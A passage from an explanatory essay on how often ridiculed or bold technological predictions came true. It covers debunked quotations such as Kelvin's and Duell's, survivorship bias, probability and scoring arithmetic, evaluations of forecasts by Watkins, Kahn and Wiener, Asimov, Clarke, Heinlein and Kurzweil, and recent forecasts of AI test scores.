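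Dreyfus's claims also need to be judged separately. He argued that people do not play chess by searching through huge numbers of moves, and a computer that examines 200 million positions a second is no evidence against this. He also argued that programmers could not capture everyday understanding in explicit rules. In 2007 he said he had won and his opponents had given up, and most researchers had indeed turned away from hand-written rules by then. Modern language models learn from examples, which is how Dreyfus thought people acquire everyday understanding.

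But in 1965 Dreyfus also took up a challenge to name a task that only people could do, and he pointed to activities such as translating natural language and solving riddles. He contended that machines able to do them "could not be digital computers". Language models now translate and converse on digital computers, so this claim was wrong, even though the method that succeeded was closer to his view of the mind than to Simon's.

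### What did the failed arguments share?

Hofstadter, Kasparov and Johnson all assumed that a machine would need something like general human intelligence to master a difficult game. The assumption was natural, because every strong player they knew of was a person who could also hold a conversation and read a book. Newcomb had reasoned similarly about flight, using birds as his guide to what a flying machine would need. In both cases the known examples shared many features, but only some were necessary.

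Optimists made the same assumption but drew the opposite conclusion. Simon treated progress in checkers and logic as a sign that computers would soon handle every problem people could. Darrach (1970) quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Deep Blue could do none of these things when it won at chess 27 years later.

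Descartes accepted that machines might do some things better than people, and thought they would reveal themselves as machines by failing at others. Deep Blue fits this description well. But he underestimated the range of tasks one machine could cover.

The sceptics also tended to identify a real obstacle and then assume that nobody would find a way round it. The number of possible sequences of chess moves grows exponentially, but this rules out only programs that search all of them. Similarly, weight grows faster than wing area, but Newcomb's law limits only flying machines that keep the same proportions as they get larger. Neither obstacle ruled out the result itself, whereas conservation of energy does rule out perpetual motion.

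The assumption about general intelligence is harder to dismiss for conversation than for games, because a chess program needs to know only chess, while a person can raise any subject in a conversation. The programs that succeeded at conversation can also write computer code, summarise documents and answer questions in many fields, so they are much more general than Deep Blue or AlphaGo. Eugene Goostman's results suggest that a five-minute chat needs little of this breadth, but a long conversation with a determined expert would need much more.

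## How misleading are the famous stories of mocked inventors?

Later writers exaggerated what Dreyfus had said about chess programs, and what other famous doubters had said too. Of the six well-known stories in the table, only the one about Goddard is accurate as people usually tell it. Even accurate stories are poor evidence of how often ridiculed claims come true.

| Story as usually told | Verdict | What the evidence supports |
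|---|---|---|
| Lord Kelvin said that heavier-than-air flying machines were impossible | Unsupported wording | He did say that he had no faith in them |
| Charles Duell, head of the US Patent Office, said that everything had been invented | Unsupported | He expected many more inventions |
| Thomas Watson of IBM saw a world market for five computers | Distorted | His son had expected five orders for one model on one sales trip |
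| The *New York Times* mocked Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in space | Genuine | Most other newspapers were curious about his idea |
| Prosecutors charged Lee de Forest with fraud for predicting radio calls across the Atlantic | Distorted | The case was mainly about how his company sold its stock |
| Scholars laughed at Columbus for thinking that the Earth was round | Distorted | They doubted his figure for the distance to Asia |

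### Kelvin, Duell and Watson

The exact sentence "Heavier than air flying machines are impossible", attributed to Lord Kelvin, has no known source, according to Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes*. But Kelvin held much the same view. In December 1896 he declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". In a newspaper interview in April 1902, he said no aeroplane would ever be practically successful. MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, still lists the sentence as a Kelvin quotation from 1895.

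People often misquote Kelvin. In *Kelvin clouds*, Passon searched textbooks and popular science for quotations of a different remark, from a lecture Kelvin gave in 1900. He found thirteen, all inaccurate in some way.

The Duell story is much further from the truth. Supposedly, as commissioner of patents, he urged President McKinley in 1899 to close the Patent Office because "everything that can be invented has been invented". Sass (1989), in *A Patently False Patent Myth*, checked Duell's report for that year. In it, Duell gives the number of patents as 435 in 1837 and 25,527 in 1899, and asks Congress to help improve the patent system. An earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, did write in 1843 that progress seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". This was a rhetorical flourish about how quickly patents were multiplying, and in the same report he named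 fields where he expected more.

Popik, in *Everything that can be invented has been invented*, found that exact sentence in a joke in *Punch*'s almanac for 1899, where a publisher's office boy says it to a visiting genius. Other people told a similar story about a patent official who resigned because nothing was left to invent. A children's sermon of 1920 dated his resignation to 1833, a newspaper column of 1939 to 1883 and an editorial of 1957 to 1836. In *Anecdote Origin*, O'Toole's (2023) earliest close match is from 1883. In that version, an unnamed examiner had quit about forty years earlier to paint portraits.

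By 1976 a newspaper columnist was attributing the remark to the head of the Patent Office in 1899, the post Duell held then. Advertisements in 1985 named Duell. When Sass asked the advertiser for a source, it referred him to two books of mistaken predictions. The 1984 book cited only the 1981 book, which gave no source.

In *Our Daily Bleg*, Shapiro says the earliest record he could find of the Watson quotation is in the same 1981 book. The *Yale Book of Quotations*, which he edits, prints IBM's explanation. According to IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. told stockholders in April 1953 that the company had taken a paper plan for one machine, the IBM 701, to about 20 possible customers. It had expected five orders and got 18. People now usually attribute the remark to his father, date it to 1943 and apply it to all computers.

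Other people did badly underestimate the demand for computers. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) quotes Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, suggesting in 1946 that one machine might be enough for all of Britain. History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM* cites a 1963 *Business Week* report that the prevailing opinion in 1950 was that eight or ten large computers would satisfy everyone. That report is weaker evidence than a document from 1950 would be, because the mistake was already obvious by 1963.

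*A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) reports that the journalist Kevin Maney checked about half a dozen famous quotations from the technology industry and found only one legitimate. Maney chose especially popular quotations, so the proportion may be better among obscure ones. Some false quotations also express opinions that people really held. Kelvin doubted flight, and some people expected a handful of computers to be enough. But the false versions make past experts sound more certain than they were, which makes their mistakes look worse.

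### The editorial about Goddard

In January 1920 the Smithsonian Institution publicised a paper by Robert Goddard, a Massachusetts physicist who had calculated that an unmanned rocket could reach the Moon. Two days later an editorial in The New York Times (1920) objected that once the rocket had left the air, its explosions could no longer speed it up or keep it going, because a rocket needed "something better than a vacuum against which to react".

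The objection was wrong because a rocket pushes against its own exhaust. Suppose that a rocket weighing 100 kilograms fires one kilogram of gas backwards at 2,000 metres per second. The remaining 99 kilograms must gain an equal amount of forward momentum, so the rocket speeds up by

2,000 × 1 ÷ 99 ≈ 20 metres per second

whether or not there is any air around it. The EmDrive could not work this way because nothing left the cone. Goddard had also tested a rocket in a vacuum in 1916 and described the experiments in his paper, so the writer could have checked.

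People usually shorten the editorial's most insulting passage when they quote it. Gizmodo's *The Greatest Newspaper Correction Ever Written* reprints the correction that the newspaper ran on 17 July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon, and the correction includes the full wording. The editorial writer said it "would be absurd" to claim that Goddard did not understand action and reaction, then added that Goddard "only seems to lack" what high schools teach every day. Leaving out the first part turns the sarcasm into a plain accusation, but the insult is much the same.

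The editorial ridiculed Goddard on a point of basic physics, but it was not typical of the reaction to him. Smithsonian magazine's *The Misunderstood Professor* reports that most newspapers treated the possibility of space flight with "intense curiosity", though some were amused and a few were harsh. Over the years more than 100 people volunteered to ride in his rocket. The Smithsonian had also given him a $5,000 grant in 1917.

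### The charge against de Forest

Lee de Forest invented the Audion, a vacuum tube that could amplify weak electrical signals. Yudkowsky's *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* uses de Forest's trial to illustrate how people reject a claim as absurd even when the underlying laws show it could be true. In this account, the authorities accused him of selling stock in an impossible project because he had said a human voice would cross the Atlantic by radio "before many years".

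The prosecutor's famous phrase, "absurd and deliberately misleading statements", appears in *Father of Radio* (de Forest, 1950), an autobiography published 37 years after the trial. De Forest was there, but he was hardly neutral about the man who had tried to send him to prison. He also recalled that the prosecutor held up an Audion and called it worthless. The prosecutor was badly wrong about the tube. Telephone companies were already interested in it, and in 1915 Western Electric engineers sent speech by radio from near Washington to Paris.

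But the prosecution's case was mostly about money. The New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913) reported the opening speech, and the report does not mention the Atlantic at all. The prosecutor said that:

- a sales agency took a commission of 50 percent on stock sold at up to $10 a share;
- the company claimed to be flourishing and paid 12 percent dividends, but the money came from selling more stock;
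- the navy had tried the company's radio telephones on its ships and found them useless.

The third allegation was about the technology, but it rested on tests rather than on how strange the technology sounded. According to the newspaper item *Telephone Failed to Work*, a naval officer who sailed round the world with the fleet in 1908 testified that the radio telephone had proved very unsatisfactory. The indictment also alleged false statements about the invention's commercial value, according to the Atlanta Constitution's *Lee De Forest Under Arrest* (1912).

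The jury convicted three of the defendants and acquitted de Forest and his colleague Samuel Darby, according to the website Early Radio History. De Forest believed that his honesty, not the value of his tube, had persuaded the jurors. Futility Closet's *Collared* (2008), a popular retelling, leaves out the stock fraud and credits de Forest himself with the transatlantic transmission.

De Forest was right that radio would soon carry a voice across the Atlantic, but the stock was still a swindle, and investors would have been no better off for believing his prediction. The prosecution had summoned more than 100 witnesses, many of whom were expected to say that they had lost everything they invested.

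### What Columbus's critics got right

Educated Europeans had known since ancient times that the Earth was round. The experts who advised the Spanish crown objected to Columbus's estimate of the distance west to Asia. He thought it was about a quarter of what it really is, and no ship of the time could have carried enough food and water for the real voyage.

Columbus's critics were right to dismiss his claim about the distance to Asia, even though the voyage made him famous. He survived because he reached islands that neither he nor they had expected.

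### What people remember

Checking every quotation would not remove survivorship bias. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that people ridiculed 1,000 claims, of which 20 were true, and that later generations remember most of the true ones but hardly any of the false ones.

| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ridiculed claims | 20 | 980 | 2 percent |
| Remembered claims | 16 | 10 | 62 percent |

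Ninety-eight percent of the ridiculed claims were wrong. Someone who knows only the 26 remembered stories would conclude that such claims usually turn out to be right, even if every story is accurate.

We cannot work out the true rate from the stories either. If 200 of the 1,000 claims had been true, the rate would be 20 percent instead of 2. But if people remembered only 16 of those, along with 10 false ones, they would tell the same number of stories. We could distinguish the two cases only by counting the forgotten claims.

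Carl Sagan pointed out that being laughed at doesn't make someone a genius, since people "also laughed at Bozo the Clown." He was a little too generous in counting Columbus among the mocked geniuses, because Columbus's critics were right about the distance to Asia.

Believers in perpetual motion also use the flight story. *Historical Perspective* tells it on a website named after the wheel of Johann Bessler, who claimed in the early eighteenth century to have built a wheel that turned by itself. The page does not mention perpetual motion, but it says that the Wrights used principles "completely unknown to Physics at the time". This is false, since physicists had known for two centuries how lift depends on speed. The error makes it seem that the aeroplane contradicted known physics, as a perpetual motion machine would have to.

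The mailing-list post *Newcomb's paper* quotes a more careful version of the argument, in which William Beaty infers from Newcomb's mistake that no disproof based on theory alone is "100% trustworthy". That is correct, but it applies equally to theoretical disproofs of machines that will never work. Inventors can tell the story of the Wright brothers whether their ideas are good or hopeless, so hearing it should not change anyone's opinion of an invention.

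### When is ridicule evidence?

Ridicule counts against a claim if people mock false claims more often than true ones. Suppose that they mock 30 percent of true radical claims and 90 percent of false ones, and that a particular claim starts with a 10 percent chance of being true. These numbers are invented too. Out of 1,000 such claims, people would mock

- 30 of the 100 true ones, and
- 810 of the 900 false ones.

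Only 30 of the 840 mocked claims are true, so mockery lowers the probability that a radical claim is true from 10 percent to about 3.6 percent. Of the 160 claims that nobody mocked, 70 are true, so the absence of mockery raises that probability to about 44 percent.

The result depends on how well the mockers tell true claims from false ones. If they laugh at 90 percent of both, their laughter is no evidence, and the probability that a mocked claim is true stays at 10 percent. Ridicule is a sign that an inventor is right only if people mock true claims more often than false ones. The stories of Goddard and the Wrights do not show this, because they include no false claims for comparison.

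The number of mockers matters only if they judge independently. If a second, equally discerning critic examines the claim separately, his mockery lowers the probability further, from 3.6 percent to about 1.2 percent. If he merely repeats the first critic's joke, the probability should stay at 3.6 percent. Ridicule spreads easily, much as the Duell quotation spread from one book to the next, so mockery from a thousand people may be no more evidence than one person's judgement.

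Ridicule also matters less once the reasons for it are known. A newspaper reader in 1920 who knew no physics could sensibly have lowered his estimate of Goddard's chances after reading the editorial, but one who understood why a rocket works in a vacuum could see that the editorial's reason was wrong and had no cause to do so.

### Is "Absurd!" worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky's claim that crying "Absurd!" has done worse than admitting ignorance depends on what counts as ignorance. He compared the absurdity heuristic with "maximum entropy", which spreads probability evenly over all the possibilities, so each answer to a yes-or-no question gets 50 percent.

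A logarithmic score can test this. A forecaster who gives a claim probability p receives

ln(p) if the claim comes true

ln(1 − p) if it does not

where ln is the natural logarithm. The score is zero for someone who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else. The penalty grows steeply as the forecaster becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Forecasters have no reason to exaggerate under this rule, because they can expect the best score by stating the probability they really believe.

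Suppose that "Absurd!" means 1 percent and "I don't know" means 50 percent.

| Forecast | Score if the claim fails | Score if the claim comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 50 percent | −0.69 | −0.69 |

If a share f of such claims come true, "Absurd!" has the worse average score when

4.61 × f + 0.01 × (1 − f) > 0.69

which happens when f is more than about 0.15. So Yudkowsky's statement is true on these terms only if more than about 15 percent of the claims that people call absurd come true. Someone who means a smaller probability by "absurd" can afford fewer mistakes. For a forecast of one in a thousand, the threshold is about 10 percent, and for one in a million it is about 5 percent.

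Yudkowsky did not count how many such claims came true. A commenter replied that he was surely right about things that looked absurd a hundred years ago and then happened, but called these "a highly self-selected sample" and thought he was probably wrong about the full set of predictions people made in 1900. The objection is sound because f is 100 percent in a sample that contains only successes, so a forecaster who gave each claim a 1 percent chance is bound to score terribly. At the invented rate of 2 percent used above, the same forecaster would lose about 0.10 per claim, while someone who always said "I don't know" would lose 0.69.

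Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if we take him literally when he writes that the heuristic had "ruled out" what actually happened. A forecaster who rules something out gives it a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single success would make the forecaster's logarithmic score infinitely bad. However, people who call something absurd rarely mean that its probability is exactly zero; when Fermi said "Nuts!", he meant ten percent.

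"I don't know" also need not mean 50 percent. If ten rival inventions might do a job and only one will, a forecaster who knows nothing else should give each a 10 percent chance. Answering "Absurd!" is then less accurate than answering "I don't know" once more than about 4 percent of the dismissed claims come true, a much easier condition to meet than when "I don't know" means 50 percent.

Yudkowsky's warning about overconfidence holds even if his comparison fails. If one in ten claims called absurd comes true, a forecaster who always says 10 percent beats one who always says 1 percent, as in the arithmetic for Fermi's "Nuts!". A forecaster who always says 50 percent does worst, losing 6.9 over ten claims against 4.7 for the one who says 1 percent. At that rate, "probably not" is a better answer than "Absurd!" or "I don't know".

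## How did predictions fare when they were written down or counted systematically?

People who score long lists of old technological predictions usually find that a little under half came true. But the figure varies a great deal with the scorer, and hardly anyone has recorded how absurd each prediction sounded when it was made.

Scoring lists of predictions written down in advance reduces survivorship bias, but some bias remains. A generous scorer can count a vague prediction as a success, and people may pick a list to score because they have already heard that parts of it came true.

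### Watkins's forecasts for the year 2000

Watkins (1900) asked experts to forecast what would happen in their own fields by 2001 and published their answers as *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years* in the *Ladies' Home Journal* of December 1900. He warned readers that the predictions would "seem strange, almost impossible".

Some of the forecasts were very good. Watkins correctly predicted that doctors would use invisible rays to see and photograph a living heart inside the chest. But he wrongly expected people to exterminate rats and mice, and electric ships to cross from New York to Liverpool in two days.

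Watkins's predictions are hard to turn into a hit rate. Mental Floss' *Fact Check* counts 26 of them, while the Long Now Foundation's *100 year old predictions from 1900* counts 25 and notes that each is a collection of loosely related ideas. One says that America and its possessions will have 350 to 500 million people, that Nicaragua will ask to join the United States, and that Mexico will be next. A scorer could count this as one failure or as several separate predictions. Even the population figure is hard to score. The United States had about 281 million people in 2000, but including the Philippines, an American possession when Watkins wrote, would bring the total to about 360 million.

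Later writers have also reintroduced survivorship bias. BBC News' *Ten 100-year predictions that came true* highlights the successes in its headline. The Saturday Evening Post's *The Predictor Who Got It Right (Mostly)* is favorable to Watkins too, although it says he was "very, very wrong" where he was wrong.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true. Experts in a field did no better than other people. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. Forecasters were worse at predicting the effects of technologies than at predicting the technologies themselves.

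### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American military strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked a panel of eight to judge these predictions and found that fewer than half were good and timely.

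Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the scoring. Each member of the panel rated each forecast on a scale:

1. a truly remarkable prediction that had come true
2. a good prediction that had come true
3. something that might still happen
4. just wrong
5. "What were they thinking?"

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 passed. This rule is fairly strict. If five members rate a forecast 2 and the other three rate it 3, the average is about 2.4, so it counts as a miss even though most of the panel thought it had come true.

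The four best-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The four worst were two kinds of human hibernation, nuclear explosives for jobs such as mining, and cheap defence against ballistic missiles. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, explains the pattern by noting that someone in 1966 who assumed progress would continue at its recent pace would have expected too much in almost every field, but too little in electronics. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* also describes forecasts as generally too optimistic, with computers and wireless telephones as exceptions. Albright recommends looking for technologies whose capabilities keep rising and whose costs keep falling.

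Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected that share to come true. A second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, supports his reading. They treated these as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", or chances of roughly 17 to 83 percent, so they presumably gave the innovations on the main list chances above 83 percent.

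The logarithmic score that penalises "Absurd!" also penalises this kind of confidence. A forecaster who gives 90 percent to each of 100 predictions, of which 45 come true, averages

0.45 × ln(0.9) + 0.55 × ln(0.1) ≈ −1.31

per prediction. Someone who always says 50 percent averages −0.69. Kahn and Wiener would have done better to say "I don't know" every time.

In their defence, they wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. We also don't know how hard the forecasts were, because nobody polled other experts in 1967 about what they expected. If informed people had thought only 20 of the innovations likely, 45 would be an impressive result.

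### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, who argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, wanted to know whether people who think about the distant future are usually wrong. He asked Arb Research, a consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and are famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that Arb ignored their fiction and searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions.

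Arb marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. Among the unambiguous predictions for at least 30 years ahead, Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. Together they got 171 out of 389 right, or 44 percent. If the 69 ambiguous predictions were all counted as wrong, the joint rate would fall to 37 percent, and if all were counted as right, it would rise to 52 percent.

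Asimov's best predictions were specific. In 1964 he wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books. But he also expected ground vehicles to increasingly travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein's record is harder to defend because he predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that people would probably still be looking for a cure, so one of the two was sure to be right.

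The writers were right in 51 percent of their predictions about what technology would be able to do and 35 percent of their predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. This fits Wise's finding about effects.

In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) gives Arb's verdict that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either." The scores depend on many disputable judgements. For example, Heinlein predicted that an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft through a continent-wide radar net. Arb at first marked this correct, partly because autopilots exist. A reader objected that aircraft have no such central control, and Arb agreed to change the verdict to ambiguous, though the reader thought it should be a plain miss. Arb published its data and offered to pay people who found mistakes, which makes its count easier to trust.

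### Kurzweil's two hit rates

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, has a claimed accuracy rate of 86 percent. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated the claim, saying that 115 of 147 predictions were correct and 12 more were "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. In *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu graded the predictions Diamandis had cited and found that 7 percent were correct.

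Other assessments fall between these two. According to Karnofsky's summary, a 2013 project found that about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. A 2020 follow-up rated 52 percent of his predictions for 2019 as false, and those rated false or weakly false outnumbered those rated true or weakly true by almost three to one. Karnofsky thinks Kurzweil was too aggressive overall but had some notable successes.

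Luu attributes many of Kurzweil's failed predictions to his habit of extending growth curves while rounding the evidence up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding "almost a half a year every year" to human life, and that within ten years it would add more than a year every year, so people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. But life expectancy in the United States was rising by only about 0.2 years per year, and by 0.1 in the groups that already lived longest. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029.

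Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing the forecasters himself. He scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent accuracy and Patrick Dixon, a writer on business trends, at 10 percent. Several others had made predictions too vague or too distant to score. Since everyone on the Wikipedia list did badly, Luu added some people he remembered as being accurate. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50 percent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent. Luu admits that choosing people this way introduces bias, so the scores are weak evidence about forecasters in general. He also used them to compare methods, and found that the accurate forecasters knew their subjects deeply and learned from their mistakes.

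Caplan's perfect score also shows why a hit rate means little without some measure of difficulty, since anyone can score highly by predicting near-certain events such as the sunrise. He mostly bet against other people's rash predictions, and his own were very conservative.

Luu's futurists did much worse than Karnofsky's novelists. The futurists may really have been worse forecasters, since several of them applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to every subject. But Luu may also have graded more strictly than Arb. Scoring the same predictions by both methods would help separate these explanations.

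### What makes old forecasts hard to score?

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been, and concluded that he could learn little from the old ones. Many were too vague to judge. In 1964, for instance, forecasters predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a forecast had to be to count as reliable. They also predicted a central store of information with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which could be true or false depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of users or billions.

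Precise forecasts can also be hard to score. In 1980 someone predicted that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion. A strict scorer would mark this wrong, although the error was only about 4 percent and the forecast would have been good enough for most plans. Sometimes the available statistics don't match what was forecast. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but one of the two sources that later researchers found counted people aged 15 and older.

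Most forecasters also left out how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Few old studies included anyone else's answers to the same questions, so there is usually nothing to compare the forecasters' accuracy with.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems by asking political experts questions with fixed answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. Random guessing would be right a third of the time on that question, which provides a baseline. His early results mostly covered forecasts of five years or less, so they cannot show how well anyone forecasts technology decades ahead.

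### Alleged false alarms

Warnings need a separate count. The best-known one, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed 88 health and environmental warnings that critics had described as overreactions. They had compiled the cases with Krayer von Krauss, from published criticism and interviews, for an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007).

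They called a warning a regulatory false alarm only if it met two conditions:

- A government had acted to reduce the suspected risk.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist.

They relied on reviews by international bodies where possible, then on national reviews, and otherwise on the scientific literature. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

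| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

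The 28 real risks include the destruction of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book dismissed. So critics' lists of failed warnings can be as unreliable as the famous quotations about mocked inventors.

The four false alarms were swine flu, a cancer label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and a feared second year of severe maize disease. The swine flu alarm did the most harm. After a new strain infected soldiers at an army base in early 1976, the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people received the vaccine, but no epidemic occurred. By mid-December officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The syndrome was more common among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people.

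Hansen and Tickner found four false alarms among 88 cases and conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". But the 88 were cases that critics had complained about, not a sample of all warnings, so the count does not show how often warnings in general turn out to be false.

The criteria also exclude false warnings that did not lead to regulation. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was false, but it is not among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of excessive regulation, but a record of predictions should count it as a failed warning. If all 11 unregulated warnings were false, there would be 15 failures against 28 real risks. That is probably too many, since one of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many of its users.

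The 32 uncertain cases matter even more, because Hansen and Tickner required strong evidence of safety before they would call a warning false, and it is difficult to prove that something never causes harm. Some of these warnings may therefore have been false alarms that nobody had yet refuted. The study is good evidence that critics often call a warning false too soon, but it doesn't establish how often warnings are right.

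### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. Herbert Simon predicted a computer chess champion thirty years too early, and Minsky forecast a machine with average human intelligence within eight years, which did not happen. Kurzweil expected the growth rate of computing power to keep increasing. Luu recalls that semiconductor engineers at the time widely expected it to slow.

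Recent forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low than too high. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from AI experts and from "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate on earlier questions. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

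The institute also asked experts to forecast scores on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming competitions. Their median forecast for 2026 was 14 percent, but the model GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on an earlier set of problems. The earlier problems may have been easier, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the forecast was too low.

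These results concern what AI systems can do on particular tests. Wise and Arb both found that forecasters were worse at predicting effects than capabilities, so someone who correctly predicts a test score may still be wrong about how the technology will affect jobs or public safety.

### Did outlandish predictions do worse?

Arb's data allow a rough comparison, because its scorers rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5. A 3 meant the prediction was speculative but followed existing trends. A 4 or 5 meant it went beyond the trend, was oddly detailed or had no trend to go on. The table leaves out ambiguous predictions.

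| Writer | Difficult predictions that came true | Other predictions that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 10 of 21 (48 percent) | 13 of 31 (42 percent) |
| Clarke | 14 of 24 (58 percent) | 115 of 253 (45 percent) |
| Heinlein | 1 of 17 (6 percent) | 18 of 43 (42 percent) |
| All three | 25 of 62 (40 percent) | 146 of 327 (45 percent) |

Overall, the difficult predictions did almost as well as the others, and the difference of about five percentage points could easily be due to chance. But the results varied greatly between writers. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on ordinary ones, while Heinlein got nearly all his difficult ones wrong. If his difficult predictions had been as reliable as his others, and each had succeeded or failed independently, he would have had only about a 1 in 800 chance of doing this badly. However, many of his predictions were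 about space travel and could all fail together, which makes bad luck a more plausible explanation than it would be if they were independent.

A difficult prediction isn't necessarily an absurd one, since a prediction can be oddly detailed without sounding ridiculous. The scorers also knew what had happened when they rated difficulty, which could have made the successful predictions look easier than they were. But Arb described the highest rating as "prescient", a word that suits a prediction that came true, so scorers may have been readier to give it to successes.

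Kahn and Wiener came closer to separating outlandish predictions in advance. Besides their 100 very likely innovations and 25 less likely ones, they listed some far-out possibilities, which Albright's panel did not score. These included antigravity, interstellar travel and the routine use of extrasensory perception. None of the three has happened, but Kahn and Wiener did not expect them to, so they do not count as forecasting errors. They do suggest that the most outlandish predictions come true much less often than those on the main list, where 45 percent did, though three examples are too few to give a rate.

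Dismissing predictions as absurd, taken to mean giving each a 1 percent chance, scores worse than saying "I don't know" if more than about 15 percent of them come true. Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions came true far more often than that, so anyone who had dismissed them all would have scored badly. Heinlein's fell below the 15 percent threshold, as did Kurzweil's and Kaku's by Luu's marking. The hit rate for bold predictions therefore varied much more among forecasters than it did between bold and ordinary predictions in Arb's totals. These lists give no hit rate for predictions that contemporaries laughed at, because nobody asked readers in 1900 or 1967 which items they found absurd.

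## What separates vindicated claims from rightly dismissed ones?

Nobody has counted how often ridiculed claims came true, so people have to judge new ones by their features. Six features plausibly count in a claim's favour: agreement with well-tested laws, an existing example in nature, a stated mechanism, evidence that others have reproduced, an effect that becomes clearer as measurements improve, and a visible trend towards the goal. Critics' rejection of a claim deserves more weight if they answer the argument instead of mocking it.

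The table scores seven claims on what people knew at the date shown. A dash means the question did not yet apply. The total counts each "yes" as 1 and each "partly" as 0.5. It leaves out the row on critics, since good criticism counts against a claim.

| | Flight, October 1903 | Chain reaction, 1934 | Chain reaction, February 1939 | Cold fusion, November 1989 | Ozone loss, 1974 | Mass famine, 1968 | Computer chess champion, 1968 |
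|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with known law | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Example in nature | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stated mechanism | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent replication | Partly | – | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Clearer with better measurement | – | – | Yes | No | – | No | – |
| Trend towards the goal | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
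| **Total** | 4½ of 5 | 1 of 4 | 3½ of 6 | ½ of 6 | 4½ of 5 | 4½ of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Critics answered the argument | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | – | Yes |
| Outcome | Came true | Came true | Came true | Not supported | Came true | Failed | Came true |

Another scorer might change several cells, but two claims clearly do not fit. The chain reaction scored badly in 1934 but came true, and the prediction of mass famine failed even though it scored well.

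### The criteria one at a time

**Agreement with physical law.** Conflict with a well-tested physical law is the strongest reason on this list to dismiss a claim. Cold fusion did not break a law as basic as conservation of energy, but it required fusion rates enormously higher than physicists expected. Agreement with physical law is much weaker evidence in a claim's favor, since the famine forecast agreed with every law of nature and was still wrong.

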